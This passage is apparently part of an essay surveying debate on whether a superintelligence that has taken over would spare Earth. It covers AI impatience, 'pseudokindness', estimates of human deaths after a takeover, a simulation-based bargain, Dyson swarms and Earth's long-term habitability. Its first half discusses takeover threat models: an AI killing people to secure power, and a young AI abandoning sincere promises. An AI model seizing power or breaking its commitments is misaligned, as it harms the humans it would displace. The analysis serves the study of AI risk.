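| Values resources 1% less for each year it must wait | 1 part in 1,200 |
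| Values resources 10% less for each year | 1 part in 115 |
| Racing an equal rival, with both doubling every month | 1 part in 3 |

In the last row, the AI that waits is half the size of its rival by the end of the month, so it gets a third of everything instead of half. An AI that would give up a billionth of its resources for Earth would spare the planet only in the first case.

Impatience would also make an AI care more about resources near Earth. If it values resources 1% less for each year of waiting, anything it receives in 2,000 years is worth about a 500-millionth as much to it as the same thing today. Other galaxies are then almost worthless to it, and nearly everything it wants is close to Earth. But Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI would have less reason to seize power, because the resources it gained might be worth much less to it by the time it succeeded. It would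 also be more willing to make a deal with humans.

### A trace of kindness

Sparing Earth would take so few of a superintelligence's resources that even a very weak wish to keep humans alive could be enough. Christiano argued in 2023 that an AI might well have such a wish. He called it "kindness", meaning a willingness to devote some resources to what existing weak beings want. He thought humanity as a whole would use much more than a millionth of its resources this way.

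A trillionth of a superintelligence's resources might be enough to provide for humans. A trillionth of the world's economic output today is about $100 a year. For an AI that controlled 4 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, a trillionth would be 400 million stars, which could support a small utopia many times over.

Christiano's main evidence is that humans, the only very intelligent species anyone has observed, have this kindness. He found it strange to be confident that AIs would have a million times less. Competition would do little to remove it, because an AI that uses a trillionth of its resources on others is barely slower than one that uses none. AIs also learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for seeming kind. He could imagine putting the chance that an AI cares a little as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

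Soares renamed the trait "pseudokindness" because he thought the word "kindness" had too many other associations. He accepted that a trillionth of an AI's resources, spent in exactly the right way, would give people now alive a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubted that the AI would spend it that way. It might grant every wish, including wishes that would kill all but the most careful people. It is also unclear whether an AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up.

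Soares also doubted that humans are pseudokind. If he could satisfy the preferences of every fish for $5, he might do it, but he would rather spend the $5 on helping the fish become creatures who understand friendship. An AI might likewise prefer changing humans to satisfying their preferences, and the results could be much worse for them.

Christiano replied that this makes decent treatment sound harder than it is. He argued that someone who tries to help creatures and finds that they hate it will normally try something else, and doesn't need a complete theory of what they want to realise that they would rather not die. Soares moved a little towards this view, becoming more willing to believe that a random AI would keep humans and warp them to suit itself instead of killing them. He gave this a probability of at least 1 in 1,000.

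*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical AI that picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" among millions of others. The AI might govern humanity forever by the values of the 2020s, when its training began. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, because they are the most numerous animals. Or it might alter people to suit its other preferences, just as even keen conservationists might alter nature to remove mosquitoes that kill children. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples rather than predictions, and expect an AI not to care even this much.

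In most of these examples, the AI does too much. Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the 2023 discussion, suggested that the simplest version of pseudokindness is not to interfere at all, which is close to what a reserve requires. An AI that leaves a planet alone doesn't have to work out what the people there want. It still has to prefer leaving them alone to improving them, and to make an exception for laboratories that might build a rival, but more possible AIs would meet these conditions than Soares's examples suggest.

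An AI that cares a little about humans might still not give up any resources to spare them. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compares this to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will buy only peaches if both cost the same, rather than spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Suppose the AI has to give up one galaxy to spare Earth. That galaxy may be only a billionth of what the AI will own, but it holds a hundred billion stars, and the AI might prefer almost any use of them to one planet of humans.

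Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI will give up a billionth of its resources, however large that amount is. He thinks people often care this way. He says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. He agrees that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to spare anyone.

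Probably the most important disagreement in the debate is whether a superintelligence would measure its losses as fractions of all the resources it could reach or as absolute amounts. If it used fractions, sparing Earth would be a smaller loss in a larger universe. If it used absolute amounts, sparing Earth would be a larger loss, because each month of delay in expanding would put more galaxies out of reach. Training on human writing may favour fractions, since people often think that way, but nobody knows whether the habit would survive in a mind that had redesigned itself many times.

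Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubts that a superintelligence that does not value humans would spare Earth. He compares kindness towards existing beings to respect for sky gods, which earlier people could hardly imagine their descendants giving up. Christiano answered that the comparison would apply to humans too, and that he didn't expect people to abandon 99% of their kindness if they had long enough to think.

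An AI that cares a little about humans could also be worse for them than one that doesn't care at all. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected to people who say that AIs might keep humans alive but don't mention that some of those lives could be worse than death.

### How likely are people to die?

Christiano estimated that, if an AI takeover happened, there would be about a 50% chance it would kill billions of people. He was arguing against the view that a takeover would almost certainly be deadly, but he still thought people should try hard to prevent one.

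He thought simple indifference was a less likely cause of human extinction than three others. AIs at war with each other might need Earth's resources immediately. A fairly weak AI might kill people, or threaten to, because it couldn't otherwise be sure of winning. Or an AI might want something specific that humans get in the way of, such as Earth itself as a data centre.

The danger from a weak AI is largely unrelated to how much sunlight it would give up by sparing Earth. While humans can still fire missiles or build a competitor, an AI may gain much more by killing them than the billionth of its resources it would use to spare them. Greenblatt noted that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. A commenter replied that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas an AI may have no use for one. Greenblatt answered that an AI could build up power slowly, and that killing people early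 might provoke the resistance it was meant to prevent.

His 2025 estimates also assume that AIs with goals their developers didn't intend have taken over. He puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%:

- **Industrial expansion:** 15%
- **The struggle for power:** 5%, if industry hasn't already killed everyone
- **AIs that actively want to kill people, or do something equally bad to them:** 4%

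If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die. Including the chance of extinction, expected deaths come to about half of everyone alive. The figures are guesses from a post he calls "pretty low-effort notes", but they show which risks he thinks matter most.

In a later comment, Greenblatt was slightly more pessimistic. He gave about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough to spend more than one part in 10 billion of their resources on keeping humans alive. He also raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people, or do something equally bad to them, to perhaps 35%. One reader of the original post thought there was only a 10–15% chance that AIs would have any motive to keep humans alive, including motives that come from trade. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of their supplement,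 they call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone".

Greenblatt counts people as survivors even if they live in shelters on a ruined planet, or as uploads who consented to uploading or would be content with it on reflection. The chance that biological humans keep a living Earth must therefore be lower than the chance that humanity survives, perhaps by a large margin, and none of the figures above estimates it.

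### Is this a test?

An AI that does not value humans might spare Earth if it suspected someone was watching. Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson on the SL4 mailing list, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* mentions a version called "anthropic capture". Matolcsi's post develops the idea into a detailed plan.

In one scenario, humans somewhere build a superintelligence that shares their values, and later settle many galaxies. They then run many simulations of civilizations that are about to build advanced AI. In some of these, an AI with other goals takes over, and the simulators test it. To pass, it must change its own code so that it will never harm the humans and will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to tell whether its world is real. The simulators reveal themselves to an AI that passes and give it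 ten real planets, while one that fails gets at most a server to run on.

An AI that takes over the real Earth will face the same choice without knowing whether its world is real or simulated. Sparing Earth means giving up one planet if the world is real and gaining ten if it is a simulation. An AI that only wants as many planets as possible should spare Earth if it sees more than a one in eleven chance that it is in such a simulation.

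A year's delay would lose three galaxies, so ten planets would be too little to offer in return. Expanding alien civilizations might also take some of the territory first, in which case Matolcsi calculates that a year's delay would lose at most one part in a hundred million of the reachable resources. He thinks people could offer ten times that. He would give the AI the full amount only if it left humans physically alive and free, and less if it killed some of them while taking power. His plan is therefore one of the few arguments for mercy that favour keeping humans alive on Earth over storing their minds.

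Today's humans can't bind the people who would have to keep Matolcsi's promise. A commenter compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi answered that a child who solemnly promised a hundred-millionth of his future wealth to action figures would probably keep his word. That is believable of someone who gets rich slowly, but his descendants might feel no obligation. A total utilitarian would also object to giving up ten planets in one world to save one in another.

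In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history constantly splits into branches, so people who survive in some branches might pay a superintelligence to spare those in others. Soares doubted that the survivors could afford this. If 75 separate coin tosses would all have to come out differently for humanity to succeed, there is only one surviving branch for every 4 × 10²² doomed ones. Even if the survivors gave away everything they owned, they couldn't buy one star for each doomed branch. Matolcsi replied that the survivors needn't be nearly identical to us. Their civilization could have diverged from ours 200 years ago, and chance events since then could have produced very different people.

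Another commenter pointed out that an AI that had already won could run simulations too, and reward the simulated younger AIs that ignored humans. If AIs usually win, they would have far more resources for this than humans would. Matolcsi thinks humans could still offer larger rewards, since some people would give up much more than one planet for Earth, while an AI that only wants planets would not.

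The plan also requires an AI that takes the simulation argument seriously before it has time to investigate it. Matolcsi admits that some very shrewd people would never give up a real planet for a reward from hypothetical simulators, and an AI might be like them. Even an AI that accepted the argument might use weapons of mass destruction while taking power, since being first could be worth more to it than the whole reward.

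Still, the human simulators in Matolcsi's plan would have a trustworthy superintelligence of their own and would check whether the simulated AI had really changed itself. The real AI would have to guess that such simulators exist, but it wouldn't have to trust anyone now on Earth. People who bargain with an AI today, by contrast, can't tell whether it will keep its word. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that a young AI could make a promise sincerely and still abandon it once it had grown up.

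Matolcsi and Soares later argued in private while working out the terms of a bet. Soares conceded that simulators could make their tests realistic enough, perhaps by finding real alien species that were about to build a dangerous AI. He also conceded that a non-negligible share of aliens might honour an agreement to rescue each other. But he maintained that the scheme amounts to an AI selling humans to aliens, who might want them for strange purposes.

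That possibility threatens a reserve even if every buyer is kind. Greenblatt thinks it about 75% likely that such trade would give AIs enough reason to keep humans alive, provided that they care about it and nobody pays more for something else. A commenter on his post replied that some buyers might prefer a perfectly preserved copy of humanity to a humanity that had changed for millions of years on a single planet. An AI that didn't yet know its customers might do best to scan everyone, use Earth for its factories, and rebuild the planet later if anyone asked for it.

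## Could Earth stay habitable if the Sun were harvested or dismantled?

A Dyson swarm of solar collectors could make Earth uninhabitable even if its builders had promised to leave the planet alone, because the swarm changes the light and heat that reach Earth. The effect depends mostly on whether the collectors orbit closer to the Sun than Earth does or farther away.

### A swarm inside Earth's orbit

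A computer running on sunlight turns nearly all of it into waste heat, which it has to radiate as infrared to avoid overheating. According to *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026), a complete Dyson sphere gives off as much power as the star inside it, and its temperature in kelvin halves when its radius quadruples. A sphere around the Sun at half Earth's distance would have an outer surface at about 284 °C.

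If that heat spread out evenly, Earth would receive about as much energy as it does today, but almost none of it as visible light. The wavelengths plants use carry roughly two-fifths of the Sun's energy, but less than a trillionth of the energy given off by a surface at 284 °C. In place of the Sun, there would be a black disc 60 degrees across, whose heat people could feel but not see. A partial swarm would do less damage. If collectors blocked half the sunlight, Earth would stay about as warm, but crops would get half as much light.

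*Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015) considers people living on the outside of a sphere, who would have the same problem. It suggests artificial lighting, or light pipes that bring starlight through the shell. Either could also produce day and night, which Earth's rotation would provide anyway.

Earth would also cool if the builders sent some of the energy elsewhere, even if they meant humans no harm. They might beam power to departing starships, or point their radiators out of the plane in which the planets orbit. Earth's effective temperature, the temperature at which a planet with no greenhouse effect would give off as much heat as Earth absorbs, is now about 255 K (−18 °C). The greenhouse effect keeps the surface about 33 degrees warmer. If Earth received a tenth less energy, its effective temperature would fall to about 248 K. The surface would cool by a similar amount, and then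 by more as ice spread and reflected sunlight. Seven degrees is about the difference between today and the coldest part of the last ice age.

### A swarm outside Earth's orbit

Earth stays cool by radiating heat into a cold sky. If the swarm lies beyond Earth's orbit, sunlight still reaches Earth, but warm machinery fills the sky and radiates heat back toward the planet.

In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, the solar-cell researcher Ian Marius Peters (2025) calculated how surrounding the Sun with solar panels would affect Earth. Panels work badly when they are hot, so they would need to be far from the Sun. A complete sphere at Earth's distance would reach about 400 K, and its panels could convert at most 25% of the light. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, Peters found that smaller spheres either get too hot to be efficient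 or interfere too much with Earth's sunlight. Large spheres convert light well but would warm Earth by 140 K, raising its average surface temperature from 15 °C to about 155 °C.

Peters suggests a compromise, a partial swarm of solar panels at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, near the inner edge of the asteroid belt. It would cover 22% of a sphere around the Sun at that distance and turn 4% of the Sun's power into electricity, nearly 800 billion times what humanity uses now. Earth would warm by less than 3 K, which he compares to the warming people are already causing. The panels would need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, almost twice the mass of the Moon.

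According to Peters's own summary, only a sphere beyond Earth's orbit could let life on Earth persist, and even then people would need some way to control the planet's temperature. The article in pv magazine ends by saying that such a sphere would not endanger life on Earth, but that is true of the partial swarm at most.

A complete swarm could avoid heating Earth much if it were large enough to stay cold. A simple energy balance suggests that a black shell about 11 times as far from the Sun as Earth, somewhat beyond Saturn, would warm Earth by about 3 K. With panels as thick as Peters's, the shell would need around 120 times as much silicon as his partial swarm, or more than two and a half times the mass of Earth. Builders who wanted most of the Sun's power and cared about Earth would probably do better to build inside Earth's orbit, leave a gap for sunlight to reach the planet, and use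 collectors that tolerate more heat than solar panels.

### How big is the gap?

Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault's fortune uses the share of sunlight that falls on Earth, about one part in 2.2 billion. A gap that let through only this much light would be harder to make than it sounds. The figures below are an original calculation from the sizes of the Sun and Earth and the distance between them.

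For everyone on Earth's day side to see the whole Sun, a shell at half Earth's distance would need a hole about 700,000 km wide, roughly the average of the Sun's width and Earth's. This hole would cover about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ of the shell. Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ matches a hole half as wide as Earth, which would be enough only if the Sun were a point. Because the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, people would see only about a 12,000th of its disc through a hole that small. If builders lost all the light that came through the larger hole, they would lose about 12,000 times as much as Yudkowsky estimated. The equivalent share of Arnault's fortune would be about $940,000, up from $77.

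The hole also has to follow Earth around the Sun. In a swarm, each collector could turn edge-on whenever it passed between Earth and any part of the Sun, losing about three minutes of collecting time a year on average. A rigid shell could have a permanent slot all the way round, taking up about 0.5% of its surface. A swarm could keep such a slot open only if its collectors were light enough for the pressure of sunlight to hold them up, because every ordinary orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit.

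Most of the light that passes through the hole misses Earth, so more collectors behind the hole could catch it. The nearer these were to Earth, the closer the loss would come to its minimum of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Builders could approach that minimum only by adding this second layer of collectors.

Through a gap in the swarm, Earth would get its normal sunlight, but it would also receive nearly as much energy again as infrared from the rest of the swarm. This would raise Earth's effective temperature by about 48 K. Builders would have to keep the swarm's waste heat away from Earth, either by aiming the radiators elsewhere or by placing a reflective ring in front of the planet, with a hole in the middle for sunlight. Either method would use little of the swarm's power but would have to work continuously.

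The table compares these cases. The first three rows assume that Earth absorbs the same share of infrared as of sunlight. It would probably absorb a larger share of the infrared, though much of the heat would stay high in the atmosphere instead of reaching the ground.

| Swarm | What reaches Earth | Change in temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, inside Earth's orbit, no gap | The usual energy, nearly all as infrared | None, but Earth is dark |
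| The same, with a tenth of the energy sent elsewhere | 90% of the usual energy | About −7 K |
| Complete, inside Earth's orbit, with a gap but no protection from waste heat | Normal sunlight and as much again in infrared | About +48 K |
| Peters's partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance | Normal sunlight and a little extra heat | Less than +3 K |
| Complete swarm of solar panels outside Earth's orbit | Normal sunlight and a great deal of heat | +140 K |

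A superintelligence could presumably manage any of this if it wanted to keep Earth habitable. But a promise to do so would need to specify how much light and heat Earth receives. Promising not to touch Earth, or even to leave a gap for sunlight, wouldn't be enough.

### Taking the Sun apart

Dismantling the Sun is a more ambitious plan than collecting its light. Jessica Taylor argues in *On eating the sun* that an advanced civilization would use the Sun as raw material, and would probably turn at least half of it into computers, other machinery and fuel within the next 10,000 years.

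Taylor observes that people rarely lose useful technologies, and that each one makes others easier to invent. She therefore expects a period of very fast progress, in which a civilization has more and more reason to run large computations. The Sun holds nearly all the nearby material for building computers. If many powers compete, whoever builds more machines has the advantage, so each has a strong incentive to take the Sun before the others do. A single power in charge might be reluctant to do anything irreversible, but Taylor thinks it would go ahead because it could later turn the machines into something else. She regards 10,000 years as a cautious estimate.

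The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that she had barely argued for the main claim, that the Sun could be taken apart at least a million times faster than it burns. Another commenter doubted the claim because pulling the Sun apart against its own gravity would take about as much energy as it emits in 20 million years.

That figure is too low. It comes from the formula ³⁄₅GM²/R, where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass and R its radius, which assumes a ball of uniform density and gives 19 million years of the Sun's current output. Most of the Sun's mass is near its centre, where gravity is harder to escape. A standard model of such a star replaces ³⁄₅ with ³⁄₂, which raises the figure to about 47 million years. As the commenter pointed out, the Sun's own heat would supply half of the energy, leaving about 24 million years' worth. To finish in 10,000 years, builders would need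 about 2,400 times the power the Sun gives off today. Even to remove only half of the Sun, as Taylor predicts, they would need more than a thousand times that power.

Fusing one kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift roughly 3,300 kilograms off the Sun's surface, so builders could power the extraction by fusing some of the hydrogen they collect. The harder problem is the amount of equipment needed. One commenter imagined reactors that each weigh a thousand tonnes and produce 100 billion watts. Enough of them to dismantle the whole Sun in 10,000 years would together weigh about one and a half times as much as Earth.

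The reactors would also give off heat. If a thousandth of their power escaped evenly in all directions, the construction site would send Earth 2.4 times as much heat as the Sun does now. The speed of the work might therefore be a greater danger to people on Earth than the loss of the Sun. Physics doesn't rule out Taylor's 10,000-year timeline, but no one in the discussion, including Taylor, showed that it could be achieved.

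### A lamp instead of a star

Earth would need another source of light long before the Sun was gone. If builders slowly removed half the Sun's mass, its weaker gravity would let Earth drift out to twice its present distance. The remaining star would eventually shine with about 4% of the Sun's present brightness, so Earth would get about 1% of its present sunlight. The builders could prevent the drift by keeping the machines made from the removed mass in an even shell inside Earth's orbit, where their gravity would pull on Earth just as that mass does now.

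Another commenter argued that anyone capable of dismantling the Sun could easily make an artificial one that looked and felt nearly identical from the ground, using less than a billionth of the power. The power figure is correct if the lamp wastes no energy and shines only on Earth. A fusion lamp would then burn about 280 kilograms of hydrogen a second, while the Sun burns 600 million tonnes a second. At 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, four times as far as the Moon, the lamp would have to be 14,000 kilometres wide to look as big as the Sun. The commenter thought the tides might be tricky to reproduce. The Sun causes about a third of the tidal effect, and the Moon would still provide the rest.

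The main weakness of lighting a reserve with a lamp instead of the Sun is that somebody has to keep the lamp running. An enemy would have to build something enormous to block the Sun, but one who controlled the lamp could switch it off. Photosynthesis would stop at once, and most of the land would freeze within weeks. Bankruptcy or a long dispute over the fuel would have the same result, even without a hostile operator. Residents who agreed to the exchange would be wise to insist on owning the lamp and storing a few centuries' worth of hydrogen beside it.

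### The quarrel over the Sun

Taylor was making a prediction and didn't say that anyone ought to dismantle the Sun. David Matolcsi, who devised the bargain with simulated AIs, expressed dismay in the comments that so many people discussed the idea so casually. He thought most people would want to go on living on Earth in their own bodies and would never vote to destroy the Sun. Doing it over their objections, he thought, would probably take a dictatorship. He wrote that the victims would include the Amish and his own mother. Others thought it unfair to suggest they wanted to round anyone up, and Matolcsi admitted he might have got too angry.

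Part of the dispute was about physics, and the participants settled some of it. A commenter called Raemon argued that keeping the Sun would also mean a terrible loss. He estimated that a two-year delay in expanding into space would put 0.00000004% of the universe out of reach, which he gave as 200 galaxies with 80 trillion stars. The percentage agrees with Toby Ord's estimate, but the number of galaxies doesn't, because that percentage of the 15 billion reachable galaxies is only six. Raemon's 200 would be right for a universe of about 500 billion galaxies, most of which are unreachable.

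More importantly, keeping the Sun need not cause a two-year delay. Ryan Greenblatt pointed to Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate that six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch most of the probes a civilization would want. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too low, the launches would take less than a month of sunlight. After that, the expansion no longer depends on the Sun, because the probes can use the stars they reach. Raemon agreed that dismantling the Sun wouldn't much change how many galaxies anyone could settle, but still favoured building a Dyson swarm around it that left enough light for Earth.

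A second argument for hurrying is that the Sun wastes its fuel. One commenter called dismantling it the environmentalist option, because people can reverse it, whereas they can't unburn hydrogen. Matolcsi supposed that the Sun burns about a billionth of its mass each year. The true figure is about a hundred-billionth, so waiting 10,000 years would use up only a ten-millionth of the Sun. This is a weak reason to hurry and a fairly good reason to wait until everyone has had time to think. (Removing some of the Sun's mass could also make the rest last longer, which might even appeal to the residents of a reserve.)

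The participants also disagreed about what people would choose. One commenter was sure that most people would accept an artificial Sun they couldn't tell from the real one if it made them more than twice as rich. Matolcsi answered that about a fifth of Americans had refused a COVID vaccine that might have saved their lives, and he doubted that such people would trust robots to run an artificial Sun. Neither of them had survey evidence. Raemon expected most people to change their minds within 500 years if nobody rushed them, and noted that no culture has lasted 10,000 years. Someone else replied that the members of those cultures died. If medicine keeps today's people alive, many of the voters in 10,000 years could be the same people who object now.

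Oliver Habryka argued for dismantling the Sun out of fairness to biological humans. Uploads can leave for other stars, but people who refuse uploading will mostly be unable to, and the Sun is nearly all the matter and energy within their reach. He thought that preserving it because a few of them are fond of it would condemn the others to "relative cosmic poverty". He would be more willing to leave the Sun to the few who stayed if almost everyone uploaded, but he thought they would need it if more than about a tenth of humanity remained.

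This argument applies better to people in space habitats than to people on Earth, who can't use much more energy without overheating the planet, however much hydrogen is stored elsewhere. A swarm that left the Sun intact could provide each of 8 billion people with a quarter as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. People supplied by the swarm would run short only if their numbers grew enormously, and Matolcsi thought they would have to limit their numbers at some point anyway. Habryka is right that people would be poor compared with what they could have had, but someone living on Earth would find that hard to notice.

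Matolcsi also calculated how people who want to preserve the Sun could buy a delay if everyone alive received an equal share of the universe. He estimated that waiting one year would cost about a billionth of the reachable universe, plus a billionth of the Sun for those who want to use it. Each billionth equals eight people's shares, so 160 people could pay for the year by giving up 10% of their wealth, and some 10,000 traditionalist families could pay for two centuries. Correcting his figure for how fast the Sun burns lowers the number of people needed for one year to about 80. The scheme works only if property is first divided roughly equally, because groups like the Amish could hardly outbid a few companies that owned nearly everything.

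Earth's residents might also choose to sell the Sun. One commenter imagined an offer of many times Earth's existing resources in exchange for it, and expected the residents to accept. Another expected them to refuse. A reserve that included the Sun and banned the sale of territory would prevent the deal, even if every resident wanted it.

Measurement would not resolve some of these disagreements. Some participants value the Sun only for its light and warmth, so for them a perfect replacement would lose nothing. Others want the actual Sun, much as someone might want their own wedding ring and not an exact copy. Participants also disagreed about whether failing to create trillions of future people is a loss. Raemon thought that 80 trillion stars' worth of value would be worth grieving for. Matolcsi compared it to a measure that would improve the world's health by the same percentage, saving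 about three lives, but that only a world dictatorship could impose. His comparison is persuasive if the share of the total matters, but much less so if every life that might have existed counts.

Finally, someone has to decide who gets a vote. Matolcsi thought that digital minds should have no say over the Solar System, because they can move to another star and most biological humans can't. That would suit the reserve, but it would effectively give the Sun to whoever is least able to leave. A digital mind that had lived near the Sun for a thousand years, with friends on a neighboring solar collector, might object that its ability to move is a poor reason to make it leave.

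## How long could an Earth reserve last?

Even if digital minds never interfere with the Sun, it will eventually make Earth uninhabitable. Fusion gradually makes the Sun's core denser, which speeds up fusion, so the Sun brightens by roughly 10% every billion years. Unless someone intervenes, this will end life on Earth long before the Sun swells into a red giant, in five billion years or more, and probably swallows the planet.

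### When would nature end it?

A brighter Sun could kill plants by starving them of carbon dioxide or by overheating them. Rainwater containing carbon dioxide dissolves silicate rock, and the carbon ends up on the seafloor. If this weathering speeds up sharply as Earth warms, it will remove so much carbon dioxide from the air that the planet stays cool but plants can no longer grow. If it speeds up only slightly, most of the carbon dioxide will stay in the air and the heat will kill the plants.

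Estimates of how long plants have left have grown since the 1980s. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, trace them from 100 million years in a 1982 study to 900 million in a 1992 study that most astrobiologists still follow. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, estimated up to 1.6–1.86 billion years, using recent data that suggest weathering depends only weakly on temperature. A follow-up, *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025), found that seafloor weathering and irregular volcanic activity made little difference. Haqq-Misra and Wolf used a three-dimensional climate model, which generally warms less than simpler ones, and got 1.35 to 1.84 billion years if plants starve and 1.68 to 1.87 billion if they overheat.

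The ranges reflect uncertainty about what plants can survive. Haqq-Misra and Wolf's longer figure for starvation assumes that cacti and some water plants can live on a tenth of the usual minimum level of carbon dioxide. Their longer figure for overheating assumes that some plants can survive a global average of 65 °C. Graham and colleagues base that limit on a grass from geothermal areas, which withstands such heat when its roots contain a particular fungus infected with a particular virus. The grass's survival is weak evidence that forests or crops could survive the same heat.

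People would be in trouble sooner than the hardiest plants. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's model, if carbon dioxide stays at today's level, the global average temperature rises from 15 °C to 28 °C in a billion years and 36 °C in 1.5 billion. The air may also become unbreathable. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, estimate that oxygen will fall sharply, to less than 1% of its present level, in about 1.08 billion years. Carbon dioxide runs low in their model, so oxygen might last longer if Graham and colleagues are right about weathering.

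Continental drift sets the earliest limit. According to the University of Bristol's *New research reveals extreme heat likely to wipe out humans and mammals*, Alexander Farnsworth and colleagues modelled the climate in 250 million years, when the continents will have merged into one. With a hotter Sun, more carbon dioxide and large areas far from the sea, only 8% to 16% of the land would suit mammals. That would be disastrous for wild animals but less so for people with air conditioning, and even 8% of today's land area is larger than Europe.

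### Three ways to keep the sunlight steady

Most of these limits depend on the Sun getting brighter. When Ozaki and Reinhard reran their model with constant sunlight, oxygen no longer declined over the long term. Someone could keep the sunlight reaching Earth constant by shading the planet, moving it outward or slowing the Sun's fusion.

Suppose the Sun is 10% brighter. Sunlight weakens with the square of distance, so Earth would receive its present amount of sunlight at √1.10, or 1.049, times its present distance from the Sun. That is about 5%, or 7.3 million kilometres, farther out. A year there would last 392 days. If Earth stayed where it is, a shade would have to block 1 − 1/1.10 of the light, or 9%. The table repeats the calculation for later dates.

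| Sun's brightness | When | Light a shade must block | Orbit needed without a shade | Year in that orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% above today's | 1.1 billion years | 9% | 5% wider | 392 days |
| 20% above | 2 billion years | 17% | 10% wider | 419 days |
| 40% above | 3.5 billion years | 29% | 18% wider | 470 days |
| 2.2 times today's | 6.3 billion years | 55% | 48% wider | 660 days |

Shading looks the easiest of the three. *The search for a strategy for mankind to survive* (2008) cites Roger Angel's proposal for a cloud of small spacecraft between Earth and the Sun, near a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth where they could keep pace with the planet. A rough calculation suggests that blocking 9% of the light from there would take about 14 million square kilometres of shade, the area of Antarctica. Building it over 1.1 billion years would mean adding about two football pitches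 a year. Repairs would take far more work, because if each part lasted a century, people would eventually have to replace an area slightly larger than Greece every year. If they stopped, Haqq-Misra and Wolf's model suggests that Earth would warm by about 13 °C.

*Astronomical engineering* (Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams, 2001) describes how to move Earth instead. A large icy body from the outer Solar System passes in front of the planet, about 3,600 kilometres above the surface, and its gravity pulls Earth forward into a slightly wider orbit. The body loses energy to Earth, regains it by swinging past Jupiter, and returns about 6,000 years later. Jupiter therefore supplies the energy and moves slightly closer to the Sun.

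Earth would need about a million passes to reach 1.5 times its present distance from the Sun. The 5% move takes about a seventh as much energy, so it would need roughly 140,000 passes, or one every 8,000 years. Each passing body would have to arrive within 10 to 100 seconds of its scheduled time. Korycansky and colleagues warn that a collision with a body only 100 kilometres wide would sterilize the planet, at least down to the bacteria. For a 90% chance of completing a million passes without a collision, the risk on each pass would have to be about one in ten million. Earth would also probably lose the Moon, unless some of the passes moved it too.

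The remaining option is star lifting, which means removing matter from the Sun so that it burns more slowly. Scoggins and Kipping (2022), in *Lazarus Stars*, calculate that removing about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year would keep Earth's sunlight constant. That is 2% of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres, and roughly the mass of hydrogen the Sun burns each year. A billion years at this rate would remove only 1% of the Sun, far less than dismantling it for raw material would.

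If the removed matter stayed inside Earth's orbit, the Sun would burn hydrogen steadily for about 20 billion years in total instead of 10 billion. If the matter left the Solar System, Earth would drift outward, which would offset some of the Sun's brightening, but the total would be only 16 billion years. Scoggins and Kipping estimate that removing the matter would use between 0.03% and 3% of the Sun's power. They do not consider the engineering, and they treat the altered Sun as an ordinary lighter star, although its core would contain more heavy elements.

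Star lifting is the only one of the three that would also postpone the Sun's red giant phase. Removing much more mass could turn the Sun into a red dwarf, and Scoggins and Kipping suggest that feeding the removed hydrogen back in could keep it burning for about 50 trillion years. Earth would then have to move much closer to the Sun to stay warm.

### Collisions and explosions

Earth could also end suddenly. Because the planets pull on each other, an error of 15 metres in Earth's position grows to 150 million kilometres in 100 million years (Laskar 2012, *Is the Solar System Stable?*). Astronomers can therefore only simulate many possible futures and count how often each outcome occurs.

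In 2009 Laskar and Gastineau simulated 2,501 possible futures of the solar system, each five billion years long. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit stretched enough that it could hit Venus or the Sun, usually with little effect on Earth. In one, the disturbance spread to all the inner planets after about 3.4 billion years. Earth collided with another planet in 48 of 201 simulated variations of that future.

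*Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (2015) found no such disaster in 1,600 simulations, and raises the possibility that the earlier one came from errors in calculating Mercury's closest approaches. But if the true chance were one in 2,501, a set of 1,600 simulations would show none about half the time. Both studies suggest that the danger to Earth is very small. It is also distant. In the simulations that *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics* (2022) reviews, the earliest disruption of Mercury's orbit without a passing star comes 1.3 billion years from now.

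Passing stars add to the risk. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, ran 2,000 simulations, each including a stellar encounter so strong that one has only a 5% chance of happening in the next five billion years. Allowing for that 5%, they estimate about a 0.2% chance that Earth hits another planet or leaves the Solar System. Most of the danger comes after the Sun has made Earth uninhabitable. The chance that a passing star changes how long Earth stays habitable is only about one in 1,000.

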